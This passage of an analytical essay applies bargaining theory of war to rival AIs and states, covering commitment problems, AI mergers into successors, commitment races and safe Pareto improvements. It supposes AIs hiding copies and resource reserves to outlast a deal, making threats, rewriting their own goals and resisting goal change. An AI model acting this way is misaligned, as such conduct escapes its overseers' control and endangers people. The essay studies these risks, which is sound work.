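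In a simple example, two rivals, A and B, which may be AIs or states, want the same resources, worth 10 units now and 100 in the future. A war would destroy 20 per cent of the value still to come, and the winner would keep the rest permanently. B would have a 0.6 chance of winning a war today, but A is about to finish a new weapon that will cut B's chance to 0.1. Both sides know all this.

If B attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 × 110 = 52.8 units, and A can expect 0.4 × 0.8 × 110 = 35.2. If B waits, A can give it at most the 10 present units. Once A has the weapon, it can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72 units from a war, so it can insist on at least 72 of the future units, leaving B with no more than 28. B therefore gets at most 38 units from peace, which is less than the 52.8 it can expect from attacking now, so it attacks.

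A might promise B a larger share of the future and mean it, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep the promise once power has shifted. B would get even 38 units only if A took no more than it could expect from a war. If A instead makes a final demand that B must either accept or fight, B will get only the 8 future units it could expect from fighting, or 18 units in all.

If the two sides could irrevocably divide the 110 units today, they would avoid the war. Both would do better than in a war if B received between 52.8 and 74.8 units, and the Nash solution gives B 63.8.

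| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 35.2 | 52.8 |
| Peace without binding promises | At least 72 | At most 38 |
| Irrevocable division by the Nash solution | 46.2 | 63.8 |

A would most like the outcome in the second row, but B won't allow it because A's future strength means B can't rely on A's promises. A therefore ends up with 35.2 units instead of 46.2.

Fearon argues that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, rather than because it expects its rival to attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian military power, which would have let Russia pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise restraint there, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He claims only that this fear made Germany much more willing to risk war,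 not that it caused the war by itself.

### The size and speed of the shift

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a condition under which a shift in power leads to war between rivals who know everything about each other. War follows if

A's value of war later − A's value of war now > total value − A's value of war now − B's value of war now

The left side is the amount of power A gains from one period to the next. The right side is what the rivals save by not fighting now. In the example, A gains 72 − 35.2 = 36.8 units of power, while the rivals would save only 110 − 35.2 − 52.8 = 22. (Powell also discounts future gains, but here the 100 units are already in present terms.)

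A smaller shift in power could allow peace. If B's later chance of winning were 30 per cent, A could insist on only 56 of the future units, so B could get up to 54 by waiting, slightly more than the 52.8 it expects from attacking. At 28 per cent, B could get at most 52.4 by waiting, so it would attack.

A slower shift in power can also prevent war, even if the total shift is just as large. Suppose the 110 units arrive in eleven portions of 10, and B's chance of winning falls from 60 to 10 per cent in ten steps of five percentage points. If A lets B have the whole first portion, B gets 10 units and can still expect 0.55 × 0.8 × 100 = 44 from a war in the next round. That total of 54 is more than the 0.6 × 0.8 × 110 = 52.8 B can expect from attacking at once, so B does better by waiting a round.

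The same is true in every later round, so A can keep the peace one round at a time. A has to give B 8.8 units of the first portion, 8 of the second, and so on down to 0.8 of the last. These shares add up to 52.8 units, exactly what B could have expected from attacking at the start, so B loses nothing by its decline. Neither side has to trust a promise about the next round.

Rivals with advanced AI may not have this much time. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (OscarD, 2025) applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence. OscarD thinks a state that builds it alone is more likely than not to gain a lead so decisive that no other country could hold it to its earlier treaties. This is a personal estimate, but if it is right, the shift in power would be about as large as possible, and rivals might go to war before anyone had built the system.

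Powell also describes a commitment problem that requires no shift in power. Rivals who keep the peace by deterring each other have to pay for weapons in every period, while a war might end that expense. If both sides are very patient, at least one will prefer war when arming uses a larger share of their resources than a war would destroy. For example, if they had 100 units of resources between them, at least one side would prefer a war that permanently destroyed 20 to a peace in which they together spent 25 on arms every period.

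In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. AIs that guarded a border instead of merging could face the same choice.

### Why better information isn't enough

Rivals who disagree about their strength can often avoid war by sharing information. But when power is about to shift, sharing information may only confirm that B should attack, because each new piece of evidence that A's weapon will work makes peace less attractive to B.

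Powell interprets the origins of the Second World War in a similar way. Britain and France made repeated concessions to Germany in the 1930s, partly because they didn't know how much Hitler wanted. As Britain learned more, it grew surer that it was unwilling to satisfy him, which made war more likely. Powell acknowledges that whether Britain and Germany would have fought with complete information is a counterfactual judgement.

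Long civil wars are further evidence. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Fearon observes that after a few years of fighting, each side usually knows the other's strength and determination quite well. Hidden strength may therefore explain why such a war starts, but it doesn't explain well why the war continues. The two sides may well know of a settlement they would both prefer to fighting, but be unable to trust each other to keep it.

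Mutual transparency could therefore solve Fearon's information problem without solving his commitment problem. It would help with commitment only if A could show B something that binds A's future behaviour, and a truthful account of A's present intentions doesn't do that.

### A laboratory test

These causes are hard to separate in real wars because leaders usually face both at once. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) therefore had people bargain in a laboratory, where he could vary each cause independently.

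In the game described in Quek's supplementary materials, two players acting as national leaders bargained over a prize of 10 points. In the first stage they were equally strong, so a war gave each 5 points, minus the loss from fighting. In the second stage, country A was stronger, and a war gave it 7 points and country B 3, again minus the loss from fighting. For the players who knew each other's losses from fighting, the loss was 2 points per side.

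Country A first proposed a division. Country B could fight immediately or agree and move to the second stage. There, A confirmed its demand and B again chose whether to accept or fight. In some rounds the computer prevented A from changing its demand between the stages, which Quek called enforcement. In other rounds A could ask for more.

If both players care only about points, enforcement should prevent war. A demands 7 points and leaves B with 3, which is as much as B could get by fighting in the first stage. Without enforcement, A can raise its demand to 9 in the second stage, because B would then get only 1 point from a war. B should foresee this and fight in the first stage, leaving each player with 3 points.

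Quek also varied what the players knew. Some knew each other's cost of war, while others knew only their own. Players faced a new opponent each round, so they had little chance to build a reputation. The computer picked nine of the 17 rounds at random, and players earned half a dollar for each point they scored in those rounds.

Quek found experimentally that the commitment problem made conflict much more common. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference. He then examined Japan's decision-making before the Pacific War to see whether the result was realistic, and concluded that the experimental and historical evidence supported each other.

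The result is more striking because the shift was fairly small. A's value of war rose by only 2 points, from 3 to 5, while avoiding a war in the first stage would have saved the players 4 points. By Powell's condition, peace was still possible. A could have kept its demand at 7 in the second stage, and both players would have done at least as well as in a war. But nothing obliged A to do this, and B had to decide whether to trust that it would.

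The stakes were only a few dollars. Quek suggests that people might be less trusting if lives depended on the outcome, in which case the experiment would understate the problem. He also accepts that his participants were not typical of national leaders, but points out that Fearon's models are meant to apply to decision-makers in general.

If so, they apply to AIs as well, but the experiment is only indirect evidence about how AIs would behave. People may offer an even split out of habit, or keep their word because they would feel guilty otherwise. An AI might do neither, or its makers might have trained it to keep promises more reliably than any human does. The participants also couldn't create enforcement themselves, since the computer either provided it or didn't. Two AIs might be able to build their own means of enforcement, and the case for merging depends on whether they can.

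### How could A tie its own hands?

A has good reason to look for a solution, because otherwise B will attack. In the example, A could share its new strength by giving B the design of the weapon. If this kept B's later chance of winning at 54 per cent, B could expect 10 units now and at least 43.2 later, so it would have no reason to attack even if A kept as much as it could. Fearon sees a similar logic in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too.

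Sharing could be easier for AIs than for states, because AIs can copy a design with almost no effort, while only one state can own a province. But B would have to be sure that A hadn't kept a better design for itself. A might also be able to build the weapon faster, which would shift the balance even if both had the same design.

OscarD suggests two other approaches for states. One is better lie detection, which could show that leaders intend to honour a treaty. This would help against deceit, but in Fearon's model even honest rivals fight, because their situation gives them a reason to break the deal later. The other is to build a superintelligence that refuses to help its own country overpower others. This would be a real commitment as long as the country's leaders couldn't retrain or replace it.

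*Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on rising and declining powers, says such powers lack an enforcer that can detect and punish defection. A merger would provide one. If A and B hand everything to a successor AI today, the successor can finish the weapon, and A will no longer exist to use it against B. But this works only if the merger is complete and irreversible before the shift. If the weapon will be ready in one year and the merger takes two, B is in the same position as before and should attack now.

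### Deciding once who to be

The advocate of mergers also argued that an agent that can modify itself can settle "who to be, how to live, from now on" in a single decision. Changing the agent changes all its later decisions, so there is no strict line between choosing once and choosing repeatedly.

In the example, A could rewrite its goals before it finishes the weapon, so that it wants B to have 63.8 of the 110 units. Once it has the weapon, A could take more, but it wouldn't want to. The original A has a reason to make this change because, by its old goals, it gets 46.2 units instead of the 35.2 it expects from a war.

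An AI could also bind itself without changing all its goals. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes agents that limit their later choices in a way others can verify, for instance by delegating some of their actions to a successor.

This reply is correct but incomplete. Powell's argument assumes that the bargainers can't commit to future divisions, and an AI that can reliably rewrite itself could make such a commitment. But the whole deal then depends on that rewrite. B has to know that the change is genuine, that A will finish it before finishing the weapon, and that nothing will reverse it.

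A small doubt about whether the change is real is enough to prevent the deal. If a false change would leave B with nothing, B should accept 63.8 units only if it puts the risk of a false change below about 17 per cent. Even if A offered 74.8 units, the most it could offer without preferring war, B should refuse if the risk were above 29 per cent. Nobody can yet prove what goals a neural network has, so B could easily put the risk higher than that.

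### Hidden copies and reserves

A hidden copy of A with its old goals could survive the deal, whether A rewrites its goals or both sides build a successor. Given enough time, even a small reserve of resources could make that copy dangerous.

For instance, a hidden copy might hold 1 per cent of the rivals' combined resources and use all of it to grow, doubling its holdings every year. The successor, which also has to make paperclips and thumbtacks, might double only every two years. The copy would catch up in about 13 years. If both grew at the same rate, the copy's share would stay at 1 per cent, although it might still find a weapon that let it win despite being smaller.

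A successor could protect itself by searching for hidden reserves and by growing as fast as any rival could, but this would use up resources that its makers wanted for other things. Dai's argument that the rivals need to inspect a successor only once, while they build it, therefore underestimates the total resources a merger would take. The successor may have to watch for remnants of its makers for a very long time.

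Hidden reserves also make a deal harder to reach. If B expects A to keep a hidden reserve, B has more reason to keep its own. Each may want its reserve only as insurance, but the other can't tell insurance from preparation for an attack.

### The danger during the transfer

A merger takes time, and each step can change the balance of power. Fearon discusses a similar problem in disputes over strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that both had clearly wished to avoid.

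Making concessions in small steps can help. Powell describes Fearon's 1996 model, in which each concession strengthens the side that receives it and leads to further demands. The two sides still avoid war as long as a small concession always causes a small change in power. This supports the plan of transferring resources to a successor gradually.

A step-by-step deal fails if one step causes a sudden jump in power, as when a mountain pass changes hands. How large the jump must be depends on which side can make the final offers. If it is the side about to lose strength, Powell's result implies that very patient rivals who are sure to lose 20 per cent of everything in a war will fight only over a jump of more than 25 percentage points. If it is the side gaining strength, a jump of any size can be enough. For an AI, the equivalent of the mountain pass might be the password to a weapons system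 or the only computing site that can train a new model.

A surprise attack is another danger. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of later punishment won't prevent this, because the victim won't survive to carry it out.

In the earlier example of 100 units, A would win an ordinary war with a probability of 0.6, and fighting would destroy 20 units. If striking first adds 15 percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning, A can expect 0.75 × 80 = 60 units from a surprise attack, and B can expect 0.55 × 80 = 44. Each needs at least that much from peace, but the total of 104 exceeds the 100 units available. With an advantage of only 10 points, they would need 56 and 40, a total of 96, so a deal would still be possible.

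Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often make war between states unavoidable, since Europe's leaders had lived in peace with the same military technology before July 1914. He thinks large ones mostly make other problems worse. But rivals who are handing over their defences may create a new advantage for whoever strikes first. They would have to arrange the steps so that neither is ever much more vulnerable than the other.

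The merging powers would also have to transfer their sources of future power. If A hands over 99 per cent of its star systems but keeps the laboratory that is about to produce the weapon, the transfer does little to protect B from A's future power.

### When the successor changes

Even if the transfer succeeds and neither side keeps anything back, the deal still depends on what the successor does for the rest of its existence. If the successor learns from experience, its goals might gradually change, and even a small change could leave one side much worse off. For instance, if the weight on paperclips drifted from 0.6 to 0.67, the successor would go from making 100 loads of each product to making 150 loads of paperclips and no thumbtacks. The thumbtack AI could not object, because it would no longer exist.

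A capable successor would normally resist such a change, just as its makers would have. It could keep records of its original goals and compare itself with them. But this would help only if it could still interpret the records correctly and noticed the change while it still cared. The risk also accumulates over time. If the chance of a serious change were one in 10,000 each year, the chance of at least one such change over 10,000 years would be 63 per cent.

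Drift differs from reneging because it can happen without anyone planning it, and both sides may lose. But a party could design a successor whose goals were likely to drift in its favour, and the other side would struggle to prove that this was deliberate.

The successor might also be free to change the deal on purpose. An agent that simply maximises a fixed weighted sum has no reason to, because the two original parties no longer exist inside it as separate negotiators. But if its makers gave each side a seat on an internal council to protect its interests, one seat might become more powerful than the other, and the old rivalry would then continue inside the successor.

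Powell shows how factions within a state can create a commitment problem of this kind. A faction may prefer a war that is bad for the state as a whole if victory would help it stay in power. Suppose a successor with two factions can get 60 units from another AI by negotiating or expect 48 from fighting. The faction in control takes 80 per cent of what the successor gets, and the other takes the rest. If peace gives the faction now in control a 50 per cent chance of keeping it and victory gives it a 90 per cent chance, it can expect 30 units from peace and about 35.5 from war, so it chooses war. The other faction would gladly compensate it for keeping the peace, but can't be trusted to do so once in control.

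The rivals could avoid this by building a successor without factions, but they would then have no one inside it to protect them against mistakes. They might want to keep an off switch, or a right to dissolve the merger and take back their resources, in case the successor has the wrong goals. Either safeguard would have to be useless to a party that merely wanted better terms. If A can dissolve the merger after a breakthrough restores its advantage, B is again left with at most 38 units, so it should attack before the merger begins. But if neither side can ever dissolve the merger, a successor with the wrong goals will be permanent.

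## Can commitments made before the talks wreck the deal?

If A can bind itself irrevocably, B no longer has to fear what A will do once it is stronger. But A can also use this ability before the talks begin to commit itself to a demand. Suppose A makes itself unable to accept less than 65 of the 100 units. B must then choose between the remaining 35 units and a war worth 32 to it, so it gives in. B could likewise commit itself to demanding 50, since A would rather have the other 50 units than a war worth 48 to it. Either way, the side that binds itself gets more than it would under the Nash solution, which gives A 58 units and B 42.

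In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) described how this can lead each side to rush to commit first, so that the other has to adapt. If both commit before either learns of the other's commitment, their demands add up to 115 units and neither can back down. They fight, and A gets 48 and B gets 32, although each would have accepted the other's demand if it had not committed itself.

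### Why both sides might commit

The table shows what A and B get, depending on which of them has made a commitment.

| | B stays flexible | B binds itself to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 58 and 42 | 50 and 50 |
| A binds itself to 65 | 65 and 35 | 48 and 32 |

Suppose A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B has committed itself. A then expects 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 48 = 56.5 units from committing and 0.5 × 58 + 0.5 × 50 = 54 from staying flexible, so it commits. If B thinks the same about A, it expects 41 units from committing and 38.5 from staying flexible, so it commits as well. A will stay flexible only if it thinks B is more than 78 per cent likely to have committed, and the threshold for B is 73 per cent.

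This is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Kokotajlo describes agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about, as both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating, and they will give in to a credible threat even if the other side created the danger on purpose. Reputation usually restrains this behaviour, because a child who hands over lunch money today can expect another demand tomorrow. It is a much weaker restraint when the last two powers are bargaining over everything at once.

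### Commitments to ignore commitments

B can defend itself by committing in advance to refuse anything below 42 units, whatever A has committed to. If A learns of this in time, it has no reason to demand 65, because that would only cause a war. But A could have prepared for this by committing earlier still to demand 65 even from rivals that ignore commitments. B could have prepared for that too, so each countermeasure pushes the race to commit first to an earlier point without ending it.

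Kokotajlo explains that which commitment counts as "earlier" depends on how much each side has learned about the other when it decides, not necessarily on the clock. If B commits at noon and A commits an hour later without having heard about it, A hasn't adapted to B. But an AI that is good at predicting its rival may give in to a commitment the rival hasn't made yet. Learning about a rival can therefore weaken an AI's position, which gives it a reason to commit before it has thought very hard.

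An AI could even make itself "updateless", meaning it would follow whatever plan looked best from its starting beliefs and keep to it after learning of a threat. Kokotajlo compares this to making a bundle of commitments at once. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself to it.

He gives an example of two AIs that only want to protect themselves. Each thinks briefly about game theory, then modifies itself to punish bullies heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution, and the other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and end up in all-out war. For the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, these two solutions differ by only 5.5 loads of paperclips and 11 of thumbtacks, far less than either AI would lose in a war.

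Even AIs that can read each other's code may face such surprises, because reading takes time. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

Each side could instead promise to drop its demand if it clashes with the other's. DiGiovanni doubts this would solve the problem. If B can see that A will back down after a clash, B can safely demand more, so A has a reason to keep its commitment unconditional.

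### Renegotiating after a clash

Even after their demands clash, both sides would prefer almost any reasonable settlement to war, so they could build a renegotiation rule into their commitments. For example, both might accept that they will divide the units 58 to 42 if their demands clash.

This rule would save the 20 units that a war destroys, but it would also change what the two sides demand. If B stayed flexible, A would get 65 units by committing and 58 by staying flexible. If B committed, A would get 58 by committing and 50 by staying flexible. Committing is therefore better for A by at least seven units whatever B does. The same is true for B, so without the risk of war, both sides would make the larger demand.

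If both sides accept the rule, they still end up with 58 and 42, so the larger demands do no harm. But it may be hard to get both to accept it. Without the rule, fear of war might keep A flexible, and B could then bind itself to demanding 50 units and get all 50. B does better without the rule if it thinks A would then be less than 44 per cent likely to commit, and A does better without it if it thinks B would be less than 41 per cent likely to. Each may therefore refuse to renegotiate, hoping to frighten the other, and if both refuse and both commit, they fight.

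The rule could even cause a war that would not have happened without it. If A demands 65 because it counts on renegotiation, and B turns out not to renegotiate, A has taken a risk it would otherwise have avoided. DiGiovanni compares the general problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

### Paying no more than a concession would

A less tempting rule gives each side only what it would have got by conceding. A would have kept 50 units by accepting B's demand for 50, and B would have kept 35 by accepting A's demand for 65. So after a clash, they get those amounts and nobody uses the other 15 units. Both still do better than in a war, which would give A 48 and B 32.

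The new rule leaves 15 units unused because sharing them would reward the side that refused to concede. Suppose A knows that B has bound itself to 50. A can get 50 units by conceding. Under the 58-42 rule, it could get 58 by demanding 65 instead, so it would never concede. Under the new rule, it gets 50 either way. Demanding even more wouldn't help A. If it demanded 67, it would still get 50 units in a clash, and B would get 33.

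However, the new rule doesn't remove all of the temptation to commit. A now neither gains nor loses by demanding 65 if B has committed, and it still gains seven units if B is flexible. The rivals could restore a small penalty by giving each side slightly less after a clash than it would get by conceding, such as 49 for A and 34 for B. A would then commit if it thought B was less than 87.5 per cent likely to have done so. That limit is still higher than the 78 per cent that applies when a clash means war.

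Each side could also make its offer conditional. A could offer to renegotiate only if B demands no more than it would have demanded from a rival that refused to renegotiate. DiGiovanni calls B's part of this arrangement "participation independence". If B meets the condition, A loses nothing by taking part, since it faces the same demand as before and does better if there is a clash. But A has to verify what B would have demanded if A had refused, which requires a very detailed view of B's decision-making.

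B could meet this condition and still demand more than it would have if renegotiation weren't available. DiGiovanni describes an AI that demands 60 per cent because it hopes to renegotiate. It makes this demand whether or not its rival takes part in renegotiation, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known beforehand that the rival wouldn't. Some researchers think a sound agreement must also rule this out, and DiGiovanni treats the question as open.

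### Safe Pareto improvements

The general idea behind these rules comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). They study players who act through representatives and can change the representatives' instructions. A change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every player at least as well off as the original instructions would have, however the representatives would have played. The players don't have to estimate how likely each outcome is. But finding such a change can be hard. Under some assumptions about the representatives, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the task is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

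For instance, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could tell their representatives to hold a lottery with the same odds as the war. The lottery would be worth 60 units to A and 40 to B, instead of 48 and 32. The improvement is safe only if each side's demands stay the same. Like the 58-42 rule, the lottery makes a clash less damaging, so it may encourage both sides to demand more.

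DiGiovanni gives an example close to a merger, in which two agents, A and B, are negotiating over the values of a successor. A insists on a 50 per cent share for its own values. B insists on 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. They could keep these demands but agree that if the talks fail, each will try to take over without using doomsday devices. This wouldn't settle how to divide the successor's values, and there might still be a war, but it would be much less destructive.

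Another safe Pareto improvement makes threats less harmful. An AI could give its successor a surrogate goal, an extra goal whose only purpose is to attract threats. Clifton and colleagues suggest making an AI respond to a threat to simulate clouds as if it were a threat to something its owner values. If threatening the surrogate goal is slightly more profitable, a rival will do that instead, and if it carries out the threat, the owner loses nothing it cares about. The successor has to be just as willing to give in as before, or the rival will go back to threatening what the owner values.

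DiGiovanni thinks it may matter whether an AI adopts a surrogate goal before or after deciding how much to demand. If it decides first, it can demand a great deal because it has nothing real at stake. A successor that already has the surrogate goal would be more careful, since it would really mind if a rival started simulating clouds.

### When would each side choose to renegotiate?

A safe Pareto improvement is better for everyone if everyone adopts it, but each side has to want to adopt it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) look for conditions under which each side would. In their model, as in Tennenholtz's, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. Each player chooses the program that seems best given its own beliefs, but it may predict the other player wrongly, so two players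 can both choose sensibly and still clash.

In their example, two AI assistants are trying to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's owner and 1 to the second's. Slot 2 is worth 1 to the first owner and 3 to the second. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and having no meeting is worth nothing to either. If each assistant expects the other to give way, each insists on its owner's favourite slot, and no meeting takes place.

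The assistants could avoid this with renegotiation programs, which work as follows:

1. Each program has a default way of bargaining. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, it uses the default.
2. If the other program does renegotiate, it works out what would happen if both used their defaults.
3. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out.
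4. Otherwise, both use their defaults.

If both programs propose slot 3 after a clash, each owner gets 1 instead of nothing. Each would have got the same by conceding, just as A and B get 50 and 35.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never does worse by turning its program into a renegotiation program, as long as the other player doesn't punish it for doing so. If the two programs propose the same improvement, both players do at least as well as before, and otherwise the result doesn't change.

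But A and B may want different improvements. If A proposes 58-42 and B proposes an even split, their proposals don't match and they fight. To avoid this, each program can announce a set of outcomes it would accept. A could accept any outcome that is no worse than war for either side and gives B at most 35 units. B could accept any such outcome that gives A at most 50. The best outcome in both sets is 50 for A and 35 for B, so the programs choose it. Announcing a set also lets A get its best result, a 65-35 split, if B turns out to be willing to accept it.

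Each program must also be able to change its set in response to the other's. Otherwise, A might add an outcome to guard against a tough rival, then end up with that outcome against a softer rival when it could have had something better.

### How much does the theorem guarantee?

The main theorem of DiGiovanni and colleagues guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome (one on the Pareto frontier). In the scheduling example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, and each owner's lowest payoff from these is 1, so the guarantee rules out having no meeting.

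The theorem's guarantee is much weaker when A and B can divide the 100 units in any way they like. One efficient outcome gives everything to B and another gives everything to A, so each side's lowest payoff is zero. Both could expect far more from a war. The theorem would guarantee 50 to A and 35 to B only if the two demanded deals, 65-35 and 50-50, were the only efficient outcomes.

The guarantee is valuable when war would be worse than surrender. In the earlier example where war also ruined things the rivals already owned, war was worth −10 to A and −20 to B, so a guarantee of zero would prevent it. This fits with the Center on Long-Term Risk's plain-language account of the theorem. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* makes the more modest claim that sufficiently transparent agents have reason to avoid catastrophic failures. DiGiovanni and colleagues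 also prove that no stronger general guarantee follows from their assumptions. Some players' beliefs will lead them to stop at the guaranteed minimum, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

The assumptions are demanding. The players can read each other's programs exactly, know how much every outcome is worth to each other, and choose their programs independently. Each also believes that offering a fallback won't make the other bargain harder. Even then, the theorem shows only that a player never expects to do worse by offering the fallback, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an indifferent player will offer it.

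The belief about bargaining harder has since become a problem. In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni acknowledges that the algorithm behind the theorem needs reworking, because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation. The 50-35 rule leaves the same temptation, since A loses nothing by being tough. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but DiGiovanni wants to confirm it formally. He also mentions unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need both sides to commit at the same time, though this still needs checking. This matters a great deal for a commitment race, where each side tries to influence the other by committing first.

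Rivals might also base their demands on crude information. If A sees only that B is willing to renegotiate, and doesn't examine the conditions in B's program, it may demand more from B. B would then have been safer if it had never offered to renegotiate.

Other researchers have recently tried to reduce how much the parties must be able to verify. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments the parties can check afterwards. For some cases, they find efficient methods for deciding whether such an improvement exists, but they show that the problem is computationally hard in others.

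### Which abilities would be enough to avoid conflict?

Clifton and colleagues include clashing commitments in a broader account of why rational AIs might fight. They extend Fearon's analysis, which names two main causes, hidden information and the inability to commit. They add miscoordination, in which a peaceful agreement is available but the parties make incompatible choices. They argue informally that their list of causes is complete except for a few implausible cases.

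The first two causes have a remedy in principle. If AIs can prove their strength without exposing their weaknesses, make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and draw lots together, there is always an efficient equilibrium. A merger would be one way to use these abilities.

But there may be many such equilibria, and A and B may choose programs suited to different ones. Better proofs and firmer commitments don't solve this, because each AI may still have to commit before it knows the other's commitment.

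Clifton and colleagues suggest that AIs could become able to start a destructive war before they can design trustworthy successors or inspect each other's workings. Even an AI that knew how to make itself more transparent might put it off because a rival could get ahead while it did the work. If an AI civilisation is very complex, the only way to find out how willing it is to fight may be to simulate it, which would take a lot of computing power.

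An AI that becomes somewhat better at making credible commitments may make more threats, and some of those threats will fail and be carried out. Clifton and colleagues are therefore unsure whether improving AIs' ability to commit would reduce the total damage from conflict, even if a perfect ability would eliminate some of its causes.

An AI's goals can also make peace harder to reach. Suppose A is spiteful and counts every unit B gets as a loss of half a unit. War is then less bad for A because it also hurts B, so A will insist on about 54.7 units instead of 48. If B is equally spiteful, the bargaining range shrinks from 20 units to fewer than seven. Clifton and colleagues think extreme spite is unlikely, but warn that training could encourage a milder form. If developers select AIs for scoring higher than their opponents, an AI can succeed by lowering its opponents' scores as well as raising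 its own.

To reduce the danger from clashing commitments, they suggest that AIs could add further rounds of bargaining, each beginning only if the demands in the previous round clash. This gives the parties more chances to agree, but an AI that expects another round has less reason to moderate its demands in the current one. They also suggest that developers write instructions for the people who oversee AIs on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage.

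### Would capable AIs foresee the waste?

Optimists expect rational agents to foresee this danger and choose a better policy. If a person can see that 65 and 50 add up to more than 100, a very capable AI surely can too.

Kokotajlo anticipates this reply and accepts that rivals would be better off if they all learned more before committing. But each one gains by committing a little before the others, so it may commit while it still knows too little to choose well. An AI may later become much wiser and still be bound by its early commitment.

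Kokotajlo also considers the objection that costly threats are fairly rare among humans. He replies that people can't easily bind themselves. A friend of his, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't commit to it. An AI, he argues, could bind itself by changing its code. It might also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. Another objection is that any AI foolish enough to rush into commitments would be too foolish to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it.

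The optimists propose a more specific policy, based on Yudkowsky's ideas about bargaining between agents with different standards of fairness. Under this policy, B sometimes accepts an unfair demand and otherwise fights. Suppose B considers a 58-42 split in A's favour fair, but A demands 65. B accepts with a probability of 55 per cent and otherwise fights. A then expects 0.55 × 65 + 0.45 × 48, or about 57.4 units, which is less than the 58 it could have had by asking for what B considers fair. B expects about 33.7 units, slightly more than it would get from certain war. If A knows that B has this policy, it has no reason to demand 65, and there is no war.

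This policy is better than a rigid demand, and it doesn't require A to adopt anything similar. But it deters A only if A knows about it before committing. If A has already committed to 65 because it believed B would give in, they fight 45 per cent of the time.

The policy also leads to more fighting when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose A thinks 58-42 is fair and B thinks an even split is. When A asks for 58, B accepts only often enough that A can expect no more than 50 on average. Since war is worth 48 to A, B can accept at most 20 per cent of the time, so they will fight at least 80 per cent of the time. If war were worth −10 to A, B could accept about 88 per cent of the time. The policy therefore works better when war would be a catastrophe for both sides than when the winner would lose little by fighting.

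The optimists are probably right about rivals that have time to study each other before either is bound by a commitment. DiGiovanni also expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, though he doesn't consider it overwhelmingly likely. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thinks the stakes justify more work on them. Both worry mainly about early decisions that leave wiser successors no choice.

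Such a decision might look sensible at the time. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal, even if doing so would make the rest of the conflict much less harmful.

Current AI models may not be reliable advisers on such decisions. DiGiovanni's informal impression is that they are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes plans to test whether models recommend commitments that would rule these improvements out.

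Rivals could agree on a waiting period before any commitment takes effect, but only if neither has already bound itself to a demand. A and B would then see that their demands added up to 115 units while they could still change them. Each might hold firm until the last moment to gain an advantage, so they would also need a rule for what happens if neither gives way.

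## Does the argument carry over to states and companies that own AI?

The first step of the argument for merging applies to governments and companies, since war wastes resources for them too, and Fearon's work on the bargaining range was originally about states. The later steps fit them less well because they can't act as freely as the paperclip AI, which has a single goal and can rewrite it or hand everything it owns to a successor without asking anyone.

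### Governments and companies as bargainers

A weighted sum needs a utility function for each side, and a government may not have one. Suppose three ministries vote on whether their country should race for stronger AI, sign a treaty or join a shared project. The defence ministry ranks them in that order. The trade ministry prefers the treaty, then the project, then racing. The science ministry prefers the project, then racing, then the treaty. By two votes to one, the ministries prefer racing to the treaty, the treaty to the project, and the project to racing. No utility function can represent these preferences, because racing would have to score higher than itself. The government's choice may depend on which two options it votes on last.

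A leader with the final say can break the circle. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favoured selling American chips to China, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took a harder line. Bessent played down the split and said that officials were all committed to following President Trump's instructions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But the next president may not want a deal that fits a predecessor's preferences.

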